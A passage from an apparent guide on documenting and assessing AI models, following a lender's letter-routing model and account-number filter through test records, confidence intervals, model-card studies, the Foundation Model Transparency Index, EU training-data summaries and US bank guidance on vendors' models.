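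The lender cannot run that search on the base model's training data, so it took the 500 letters from September and October 2026, several months after the developer released the base model.

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend a separate entry for each use of a dataset in training. The router's record would have one entry for the lender's letters and a much less detailed one for the base model's 15 trillion training tokens. If a developer can't list every source, they suggest describing the kinds of sources and how a source would have been included, for example through a web crawl. Even that description would help the lender, because a crawl that skipped discussion forums probably missed borrowers' complaints.

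### Assumptions that somebody can check

The lender's statement of purpose assumes that next year's letters will resemble those of the past three years. Nobody is likely to notice when this stops being true unless the record also gives the basis for the claim, the sign that it has failed, and the person who watches for that sign:

| Claim | Basis | Sign that it has failed | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
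| Next year's letters will resemble those of the past three years | No topic's share of letters moved by more than 2 percentage points from 2023 to 2025 | Staff send back more than 10% of letters in a month, or the lender launches a new product | Complaints manager |
| The filter removes account numbers | The vendor's test report; no misses in the first weekly check of 50 letters | Any missed number in a weekly check | Data protection officer |
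| The router reads long letters as well as short ones | The base model's stated limit is far above the longest letter; no separate test yet | Accuracy on letters of more than three pages is over 5 points below the rest | Head of the data team |

Writing down the basis for each assumption shows how weak some of them are. The third claim is based only on a technical limit. A model can accept a long letter and still miss its point, so the lender should run that test soon.

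The second claim is less well supported than it looks. If the filter missed the account number in 6% of letters, there would still be about a 5% chance of drawing 50 letters without a miss. One clean week therefore only makes miss rates above about 6% unlikely, and a filter that missed that many would be very bad. After 20 clean weeks, or 1,000 letters, that limit falls to about 0.3%, provided the vendor has not changed the filter in the meantime.

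The warning sign also needs a sensible threshold. The lender receives about 1,300 letters a month. If the router gets 7% wrong and staff notice every mistake, they will send back about 91. Chance alone will sometimes raise that to 105 or 110, but hardly ever to 130 (10%). A threshold of 8%, or 104 letters, would produce a false alarm about once a year, and people soon ignore alarms that are usually false.

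In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) take this approach further by converting phrases in the EU AI Act, such as "appropriate levels" and "possible biases", into numbers that a program checks during the automated testing and release of software changes. Their framework has 43 such checks, and they tried it on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator. They base the robustness thresholds partly on the provider's own documented results and partly on a minimum taken from the state of the art.

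A program will enforce a threshold whether it is lax or strict, so someone still has to justify the number. But an auditor can challenge "10% in a month" much more easily than "performance remains appropriate".

### Test results

A test score is hard to interpret without the exact set-up that produced it. The router receives each letter with an instruction that lists the nine departments. Rewording the instruction or reordering the list may change the score, even if the model stays the same. The lender should therefore keep the full instruction and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. It should also record whether the filter was on, because the router may do worse on letters with gaps left by the filter.

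NIST is working separately on how to run tests. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* covers a draft on automated benchmark tests for language models. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) covers a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own aims.

The router sent 465 of the 500 letters, or 93%, to the right department. Another 500 letters would probably give a slightly different figure, so the lender should report a range. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval. It contains every true accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the result, meaning that the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors of it. If p is the observed share, n the number of letters and z = 1.96, the interval is:

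centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.93 and n = 500, the interval is about 90.4% to 94.9%, with a centre of 92.7% and a half-width of about 2.3 percentage points. The centre is slightly below 93% because the formula moves the estimate towards 50%, roughly as if the lender had added two right answers and two wrong ones, but with 500 letters this makes almost no difference.

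The choice of method for calculating the interval matters more for small groups. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting a margin of error is unreliable when the score is close to 100%. If the router got 40 out of 40 letters right, the shortcut would give a margin of zero, as if the lender had proved that the router never fails. The Wilson interval would run from about 91% to 100%.

Of the 500 letters, 40 came from people whose first language is not English, as far as two clerks could judge from the wording. The router got 32 of these right (80%, with an interval of about 65% to 90%) and 433 of the other 460 (94%, with an interval of about 92% to 96%). The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is very uncertain.

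To reduce this group's margin of error to about 5 points either way, the lender would need around 250 of their letters. It could collect them on purpose, but it should then leave them out of the overall score or give them less weight, because the group would otherwise be overrepresented. The lender should also decide which groups to compare before it sees the results, because if it compares 20 groups, it will quite likely find one that looks bad by chance.

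The interval accounts only for chance variation in which letters were sampled. If the clerks who decided the right department for each letter were often wrong, or if next year's letters are different, the true accuracy could easily fall outside it.

Here are a poor record and a good record of the same test:

| | Poor entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | The router | Router version 3 (hash on file), instruction text 7, temperature 0, filter on |
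| Letters | Recent customer letters | 500 drawn at random from the 2,650 that arrived in September and October 2026; 18 are near copies of training letters |
| Measure | Accuracy | Share for which the router's first choice matched the department that two clerks chose independently; a third clerk settled disagreements |
| Result | 93% | 465 of 500, or 93% (95% interval 90.4% to 94.9%); 92.7% without the near copies |
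| Groups | Works well for all customers | Non-native writers: 32 of 40, or 80% (65% to 90%). Others: 433 of 460, or 94% (92% to 96%) |
| Not tested | – | Handwritten letters, letters with two complaints, deliberate attempts to mislead the router |
| Date and people | – | 9 November 2026; names of the tester and the reviewer |

A complaints manager who read only the poor entry would have no reason to act. After reading the good entry, the manager could take the obvious precaution of having a clerk check letters from non-native writers until the router improves.

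The default model profile would not require the lender to go this far. In that profile, Amironesei and Dunietz make confidence intervals and separate results for different groups optional.

### Detail, readability, currency and secrecy

The good entry is too detailed for a clerk who only wants to know when to distrust the router. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that longer documents give readers more of what they need but are harder to understand, write and keep current. They suggest writing separate versions for different readers, or structuring the document so readers can skip what they do not need. The clerk's version might be a single line on the screen: "Check the department yourself if the English is unusual."

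Simplifying documentation is harder than it looks. Winecoff and Bogen cite a study in which people without technical training used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion misidentified the model's basic purpose. The lender should ask a few clerks what they would do after reading its one-line warning.

Separate versions can also become inconsistent. If the 93% appears in four documents, somebody will eventually update it in some and miss the others. It is safer to keep each number in one place, with a date, and have the other documents refer to it. The lender can also leave out details that nobody will act on, since every extra entry is one more to revise when it retrains the router.

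Detailed documentation can also conflict with the need for secrecy. A precise description of which account numbers the filter misses would help the vendor fix it, but it would also help a thief. Reporting results for a very small group, such as bereavement letters from a single village, can identify a person. Amironesei and Dunietz reasonably advise leaving private and proprietary information out of public documents, but a company can use that advice to justify omitting almost anything embarrassing. The 80% figure for non-native writers identifies nobody and would be of little use to an attacker, so the lender would have no good reason to hide it. If the lender does leave something out, it should record internally what it omitted and why.

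### Who writes the records, and when

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend starting documentation before the dataset or model exists, for example by describing the planned data sources, and revising it as the work proceeds. They advise having the people who did each piece of work describe it, rather than leaving the job to one person. A "documentarian" should coordinate them, ask questions and track progress. Managers should provide time and money for documentation and give credit for it in performance reviews.

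Research supports this advice. Besides the 37 proposals, Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 22 papers with evidence on how documentation works in practice. They found that organisations seldom prioritise it unless a regulation or client requires it, and that developers expect little credit for it when they seek promotion. The people who write the records are often not the ones who benefit from them. Under time pressure, writers copy text from other systems' records, even where it does not apply, or leave questions blank. If they wait until the end, they forget details, and reconstructing them is slow and unreliable.

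For example, the engineer who removed the lender's 1,900 non-English letters could write down that number in a minute the same day. A year later, somebody would have to find the original export and rerun the filtering, if the lender still had both.

Continuous documentation also takes effort, and Amironesei and Dunietz warn that it can overburden a small organisation. Four short entries might be enough for a project the size of the router: one before collecting the letters, and one each after filtering them, fine-tuning and testing.

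Even people who are paying attention to a record miss errors in it. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) gave 16 people with data science experience an incomplete model card and the code it described. The card contradicted the code on the software library, the training settings and the description of a data feature. The researchers encouraged the participants to improve the card's accuracy but did not mention these errors. Half of the participants used DocML, a tool that displays the standard headings beside the code, explains what belongs under each and links parts of the card to the relevant code.

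Nobody fixed all three errors. The eight people without the tool made 10 corrections out of a possible 24, and the eight with it made 9. Three of the tool's users added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input, while nobody in the other group did. The experiment was small, and each of the two tasks lasted only about 20 minutes, so people with more time might have caught more. Still, it suggests that headings and reminders help people remember topics but not notice errors. To find false statements, the lender would do better to have a colleague compare the record with the code line by line.

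### Drafting records automatically

Language models can write a model card in minutes. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested this approach on 48 popular Hugging Face models that already had long, detailed cards. They removed each card, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the model's remaining files and any research paper, and asked for a new card with a source for every statement. A panel of language models then checked each section against the sources it cited.

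According to these checkers, 26 of the 48 cards (54%) were entirely correct. The other 22 had one to three faulty sections each. About 60% of the errors contradicted the cited source, often by getting a dataset's size or a training setting wrong. Another 23% were claims the sources did not support, such as a guess about a model's language based on its name. These errors are hard to spot because the text reads well and comes with a citation.

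The result may somewhat overstate the new cards' accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the two main checkers, so it was partly checking its own output, and the researchers did not verify the verdicts by hand. A correct card can also leave out a lot. The section naming the training datasets was empty in 17 of the new cards, compared with 3 of the originals. In some cases, the information had probably existed only in the card that the researchers removed.

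Toma and colleagues also tried an easier task, in which an older Gemini model only had to rearrange the existing cards under standard headings. It kept a median of 94% of the information, but in the worst case it lost more than half. Although its instructions forbade new content, it added or misread something in 147 of 1,440 sections (10.2%). These errors were most common in the sections on intended users and on ethics, where the model tended to write what such sections usually contain. For example, it listed researchers, developers, businesses and educators as users when the original card named few or none of them.

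Omissions were the main weakness in a larger test. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write cards for models and datasets from research papers alone. They compared these with 2,541 reference cards, which a group of language models, including two of the ten, had compiled from the papers, code and web pages. The best performer, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, rarely made things up, scoring 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness on model cards. But it left out about 21% of the fields in the reference model cards and 30% of those in the dataset cards. Also giving it the code and web pages made almost no difference, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the omissions to its difficulty in finding facts scattered through long documents.

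All ten models did worse on datasets than on models, probably because research papers contain little about privacy, security or maintenance. However, *Less Is More?* (2026) found that extra context about a dataset can make a language model's description of it worse.

Both card-writing studies used language models from 2025, and newer ones probably copy figures more accurately and miss less. The lender would still lack a research paper for its router, the source that Toma and colleagues found most valuable. A program can reliably copy the version numbers, hashes, settings and letter counts from the lender's files. But the files do not explain why letters in Spanish were left out or why next year's letters are assumed to be similar. A language model asked to fill in those entries may well produce something plausible, so the staff who made the decisions should write them.

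## What published model documentation leaves out

A supplier's public documents usually explain how to run a model, what its licence allows and how well it scored on well-known tests. They rarely describe the training data in detail, and they often omit how the developer ran the tests and what it has learned about the model since release. The lender should expect to write "not disclosed" in several places in its records, even if it chooses a reputable developer.

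### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the broadest measurement of what companies disclose about their leading models. ("Foundation model" is the researchers' term for roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model.) The index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

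Each indicator specifies what a company must disclose to earn the point. For public datasets, for example, it must name the five largest sources by volume. A company that lacks some information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, can still earn the point by naming whoever has it.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and additions raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

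For the six reports they compiled, the researchers also had an AI agent search for the same information. On average, the agent found information they had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on 8. Published facts are evidently easy to overlook, so the lender should ask the supplier about any fact it cannot find in the documents before recording it as undisclosed.

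### Who scored what

The average was 40.7 out of 100:

| Company | Model | Downloadable | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 39 | −2 |
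| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 | New |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 14 | New |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 | New |

No 2026 edition appears to exist yet. The companies have mostly moved on to newer models, so the scores are now a better guide to their habits than to their current products.

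The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of the model's risks. With so few companies, the comparison is only a rough guide for the lender.

The scores also vary widely by subject:

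| Subject | Average share of points | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Size, languages and contents of the training data | 15% | Eight companies earned nothing |
| Use of the model after release | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its model |
| Computing resources | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclosed the amount of computation in the final training run |
| Customers, products and benefits | 29% | Four companies earned nothing |
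| How the company acquired its data | 31% | Only IBM named its sources of licensed data |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies published risk test results when they released the model |
| Release and updates | 69% | Every company publishes a change log, but six do not explain how they number and retire versions |
| Acceptable use | 69% | Every company lists permitted and prohibited uses |

The lender will therefore easily find a developer's restrictions on using a model, but it will have much more trouble finding details of the training data, which matter more when the router starts making odd mistakes.

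Companies now often say that they are withholding information. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 30, and sometimes gave a specific reason, such as the risk that details of its training data would help attackers poison that data. An explicit refusal is more useful to the lender than silence, because the lender can record the refusal and stop looking.

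### Did companies really become more secretive?

The average was 58 in 2024, but much of the fall since then comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and revised, split or merged old ones to make the other 36, often with stricter requirements.

The two years' averages also cover different companies. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the nine companies that appeared in both years averaged 49. Those nine lost only 5 or 6 points on average, compared with a 17-point drop in the overall average. Stricter indicators could easily explain a loss of 5 or 6 points, but they don't explain why IBM gained 31 points under the same rules when Meta lost 29.

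How much companies disclose also depends on whether they take part in transparency indexes. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score rose from 37 to 58 in about six months on identical indicators. Much of that rise came from companies disclosing new information in their reports for the index, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. According to the index's official results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025.

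Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, probably in part because it didn't write its own report in 2025, as it had the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the rest. The researchers also scored a different kind of model that year, since Medium 3 isn't downloadable and Mistral's leading model in 2024 was.

Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to explain away, because Meta wrote its own report and its leading model was downloadable in both years. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, points out that Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4.

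The clearest evidence of growing secrecy is that companies withheld information in 2025 that they had disclosed in 2024, since new indicators cannot explain these omissions. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing, but neither did so in 2025. Meta had disclosed both the type and the number of chips it trained on, but for Llama 4 it disclosed only the type and the total hours of use.

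### Why a downloadable model can still be undocumented

Five companies in the index had released the weights of models, meaning the values of their trained parameters, so anyone could download and run those models. These companies averaged 50 points, and the other eight averaged 35. Most of that gap is due to IBM. Without it, the other four averaged 39, and three of the best known, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

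A developer who releases a model's weights also discloses its size and structure, even without documenting them, because software needs both to run the model. All five open developers earned at least 75% of the points for basic information about the model, while six of the eight closed ones earned none.

A model's weights do not include its training text, and nobody can reconstruct a list of sources from them. IBM earned all five points for disclosing the size, languages and contents of its training data, while AI21 Labs earned none. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned one point each, for stating how much data they used. The developer of the lender's base model similarly published the figure of 15 trillion tokens and little else about its training data.

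Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about newer models. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, which shows that full disclosure is possible.

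Wan and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy about data to copyright lawsuits, but they also note that companies under similar pressure behave very differently, so disclosure must also depend heavily on each company's choices. IBM earned every point for data and computing, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM may have had less to protect, since it put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million. That model is close in size to the lender's, so a buyer of small models may well have a better-documented alternative.

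### The EU's training-data summaries

EU law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, the subject on which they had disclosed least. They were slow to do so. In December 2025, four months after the requirement took effect for new models, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released models without a meaningful summary.

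In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of the content used to train general-purpose AI models (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four summaries, none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

They graded these documents with 242 checks, each worth zero, half or full marks and weighted by importance. The checks produce two scores. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether readers can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it, for example to enforce their copyright. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Under the form's question about the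 use of public data, the Phi-4 document reads "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Many more summaries have appeared since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running review by the same team at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 in early December and had graded 64. Of those, 11 received a B+ or better for usefulness, 26 a C or C+, and 27 a D+ or lower. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+, and both of Google's received a C. Most of the top grades went to smaller developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

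AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes what the summaries published by August left out. Developers are supposed to list the main websites they crawled, but none did. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which edition they used. Others wrote vaguely that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, or that they "may use" a method to filter illegal content. Some summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, away from its model documentation.

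With these omissions, the lender's plan to look for the consumer forum in the base model's summary would fail. Knowing just the edition of Common Crawl would help, because the lender could check whether that edition included the forum.

A low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who fill them in. A short document can also get a high grade. Bria AI received an A for usefulness in January partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the form has relatively few questions about such data.

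The team also lists 46 models that, in its preliminary judgement, need a summary but do not seem to have one. They include recent models from IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the Transparency Index. The lender should therefore check the documents for the particular model it wants, whatever the developer's reputation.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

The base model's card is probably the first document the lender will read. A 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, found cards for only 44.2% of the models it examined on Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models had one by January 2026. The difference between these figures does not measure progress, because the newer study looked only at the most popular models.

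In the same study, the researchers searched the 500 cards for words connected with the risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. They reported that 376 cards (75%) contained safety information. The standard was low, since one relevant word was enough for a card to count under a risk, yet only 183 cards contained a term related to harmful bias. Many safety sections gave a general warning, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or an observed failure.

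*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, of 100 model cards, more than 90% covered the model's architecture, its performance measures and the computing power it needs. About 60% listed uses to avoid, and about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's behaviour. A warning that a model handles very short texts badly would belong under uses to avoid, so the lender might not find one even if the developer knew of the problem.

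A complete model card is only weak evidence that a model performs well. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reviewed 500 cards by hand, compared their completeness with the models' performance in its own tests, and found only a weak positive correlation.

### Do better cards bring more downloads?

If users preferred well-documented models, developers would have a reason to write better cards even without a law requiring them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, looked for a link between documentation and popularity among 66,909 Hugging Face models. They compared the 10% most downloaded in the past month with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the bottom group.

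The medians make the difference look larger than it is. Wu and colleagues measured it with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one, minus the probability that it has a shorter one. The delta was 0.296, which they class as small. Ignoring ties, the popular model has the longer card in about 65% of random pairs.

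The kind of documentation matters more to the lender than its length. Popular models' cards had more code examples and more links to research papers and GitHub code than other models' cards. Developers in both groups were about equally likely to name a dataset, declare a licence or report test results in the card's structured fields. Users seem to favour cards that help them run a model, which gives developers little reason to explain what they trained it on.

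The study of the 500 most downloaded models found no meaningful link between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related words in its card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer mattered more. Cards for Meta's and Google's models tended to contain many such words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. These results are compatible with the findings of Wu and colleagues, because the study covered only very popular models and counted governance-related words instead of measuring card length.

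Neither study shows that a longer card attracts users. A large company can afford both a good writer and a good model, and a developer may improve a card after the model becomes popular. The lender cannot infer from a million downloads that somebody has checked the documentation.

### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Developers of the most advanced models often publish a longer "system card" or technical report, which mostly covers tests. In the Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and instructions needed to reproduce them. A small change in the instructions can change a score, as with the lender's router.

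No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without that figure, a buyer cannot tell whether a model's high test scores reflect ability or memorized answers.

Companies reported less about safety. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Five companies named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that companies report less about safety because good capability scores help sell models, while a published risk could be used against the company in a lawsuit.

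Some documents are also published too late to help. Google's model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 came out well after the model, and Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned Google about its earlier promises to publish them. A company that built a product on Gemini 2.5 before they were published would have chosen the model without either document.

Information about what happens after a model's release is even scarcer. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, describes progress in documenting post-release impacts as uneven. It also warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct this information to private channels.

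### Disclosure, usefulness and truth

All these scores can be criticised for rewarding disclosure without evidence that it is accurate or helps anyone. A company could earn a point in the index for a sufficiently detailed but inaccurate description of its data cleaning. The scorers worked from documents and correspondence, and did not inspect the companies' training data. Skill at filling in forms may also raise a company's score, since almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the researchers' sample answers.

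Every indicator also counts equally. Disclosing an organisation chart of the development team earns one point, the same as disclosing the overlap between training and test data, which is far more useful to a buyer.

Wan and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". In 2025, a company had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised the model for in the later stages of training. To earn a point for a repeatable test, it had to publish the code and the instructions.

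These changes address the complaint about usefulness fairly well but do much less about accuracy. Outsiders can check a test result if they have the code, but they cannot check a statement about training data they have never seen. That requires access to the developer's files, so the work falls to auditors.

A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, which shows only that there is something to check. If a developer has published nothing about its data, the lender can be sure of having no documentation of that data to review. Small differences between totals, such as OpenAI's 35 and Meta's 31, should not influence the lender's choice.

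The individual answers are more useful than the totals. The lender could pick the ten or so indicators that affect its router, such as the languages in the training data, the earlier models the developer built on, and the policy on retiring old versions. If the index doesn't cover the developer of its base model, the lender can send that developer the same questions.

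## Assessing a supplier's model before relying on it

A supplier's documents will leave some of the lender's questions about the model unanswered. The lender can answer some of these by testing the model, and has to decide whether it can accept not knowing the rest. An organisation usually starts by defining the use and the harm if the model fails, then collects the supplier's records, lists what they do not answer, tests the model on its own data, checks the files and their source, and finally adopts, limits, replaces or refuses the model. If the model is downloaded, the organisation has to check the files before testing, because opening some model files can run hidden code.

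US bank supervisors have written the most developed guidance on assessing suppliers' models. The OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve issued model risk guidance, which banks call SR 11-7, with a section on vendors' models. In April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The 2011 text still gives the better list of things to ask a supplier for.

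### Defining the use and the harm

In the 2026 guidance, the agencies tell banks to rank models by "materiality", which combines exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on the output) and purpose (what the bank uses the model for). For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to know that the model exists, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it matter more. The agencies add that an accurate model can still carry high risk if people misuse it.

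The lender should describe how it will use the model before reading any sales material, since it can easily adopt a vendor's list of features as its own requirements. For the account-number filter, it might write: "The filter removes account numbers before department staff read a letter. If it misses one, unauthorized employees can see the number, and nobody will notice unless a clerk checks."

The organisation should then work out how many people the model's errors would affect. If about 400 of the 1,300 letters that arrive each month contain an account number, every 1% of those letters that the filter misses exposes about four customers a month. The data protection officer decides that 20 a month is tolerable, given a clerk's weekly check, so the filter has to catch at least 95% of the letters with account numbers.

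The lender is doing this late, because it switched the filter on after reading the vendor's test report. The agencies say validation generally comes before first use, but accept that an urgent need may not allow it. In that case, a bank should pay more attention to the model's limits, tell the people affected about them, and restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

### Listing what the records do not answer

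Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to require vendors to explain a product's design and intended use, provide test results, and state its limits and assumptions. They were also to find out what data the vendor had used and whether it resembled their own. The lender can set what it needs beside what it received:

| What the lender needs to know | What the vendor supplied | What the lender can do |
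|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on scanned letters | One figure, 95%, with no description of the test | Test the filter on its own scans |
| How the filter recognises a number | "Proprietary" | Vary the letters and see what changes |
| Whether the filter runs on another company's model | No answer | Ask again, and assume that it might |
| Whether the vendor keeps the letters | A statement that it deletes them after 30 days | Ask for an outside auditor's report |

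The lender can fill the first two gaps by testing. It can't test from outside whether the vendor deletes the letters, so it needs evidence from someone who has checked the vendor's systems.

The agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, which covers all suppliers, allows for such gaps. It says a bank that cannot get the information it wants should document the limits of its review, work out what risks they create and consider alternatives. *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups, quotes this passage to argue that examiners should not criticise banks for lacking information that no vendor will sell them.

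### What questionnaires are good for

Many large buyers collect records by sending every supplier the same questionnaire. Banks typically ask about a company's finances, legal compliance, information security and incident reporting, most of which suppliers have usually documented. Questions about a particular model get less useful answers, because the person who fills in the form may not know the details and the engineers who do may not be allowed to share them.

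The industry groups held a roundtable with banks, technology companies, and current and former regulators, and report two reasons vendors answer banks' questions poorly. Newer vendors often don't know what banks must ask and are unprepared to respond. Dominant vendors do know but can refuse to answer, so banks may get no development information, test results or performance data from them. The groups add that even a cooperative vendor of an opaque AI system may be unable to supply everything a bank wants. Their account is plausible, but it includes no counts of unanswered questions, and the groups want examiners to be lenient about missing information.

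Good evidence on how often the answers are true is harder to find. They should be treated with caution because the supplier knows which answer will win the sale, and a yes-or-no question makes that answer easy to give. The 2011 guidance treated a model's developer as an important but not objective source of information, and told banks not to rely on the developer alone. An answer can also be accurate without helping the bank assess the product. Proofpoint's *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products*, the security company's standard reply to banks asking about SR 11-7, says that Proofpoint "does not build financial models". That may be a fair reading of the guidance, but a bank still has to ask how often the product fails.

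The lender will learn more by asking for a document or a number than by asking a yes-or-no question. A supplier can easily say yes to "Do you test the filter for accuracy?" It is much harder to carelessly answer "Please send your latest test results, with the date, the version, the number of letters and the share that were scans." The lender should include a few questions whose answers it can check for itself, and trust the other answers less if the supplier gets those wrong.

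Standard forms may cut the repetition. *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* (Crosman, 2026) reports growing interest in a financial industry council's label that describes data and its sources. Some banks already use AI to process suppliers' questionnaires. This saves reading time, but the answers may still be false.

### An acceptance test for the filter

The vendor claims its filter catches 95% of letters containing account numbers. To check this, two clerks read incoming letters until they have found 200 that contain account numbers. They do this without using the filter, because it would score close to 100% on letters in which it had already found a number. A letter counts as caught only if the filter removes every account number in it.

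The lender should choose the pass mark in advance. Even a filter that really catches 95% will rarely catch exactly 190 letters out of 200. With a pass mark of 184, the lender would wrongly fail such a filter about 2% of the time, and about 5% of the time would pass one that catches only 88%.

The filter catches 176 letters, or 88%, and fails. If the vendor's claim held for these letters, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the score) would be:

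√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.0154, or 1.54 percentage points

The result is 7 percentage points below the claim, or about 4.5 standard errors. The claim implies about 10 missed letters, and the lender found 24. If the claim were true, chance would produce 24 or more misses in about one test in 14,000. The usual bell-curve approximation gives one in 360,000, which is too extreme because the approximation is inaccurate for rare events. Either figure makes bad luck an implausible explanation. The filter's true rate on letters like these is probably between 83% and 92%, calculated by the Wilson method.

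The clean weekly check was weak evidence because it covered only 50 letters, and only about 15 of those would have contained an account number.

None of this shows that the vendor lied. The test shows that the 95% does not hold for the lender's letters, with the filter set up as the lender has it. There are several innocent explanations:

- The vendor may have used different letters. Suppose the filter caught 115 of the lender's 120 typed letters (96%) but only 61 of its 80 scans (76%). A vendor that tested only typed text could have measured 95% quite honestly.
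- The vendor may count numbers where the lender counts letters. If a filter catches 95% of numbers and its misses are independent, it will fully clean about 90% of letters with two numbers and 86% of those with three.
- The vendor's test may have been small. A score of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%.
- The lender may have chosen the wrong settings.

To judge whether the vendor was honest, the lender would need the vendor's own test record and some idea of what the vendor knew. If the vendor never tried scans, its claim was too broad, but if it had poor results on scans and left them out, it misled its customers. The score of 176 out of 200 is consistent with both cases. A score of 190 also would not have shown whether the vendor deletes letters after 30 days.

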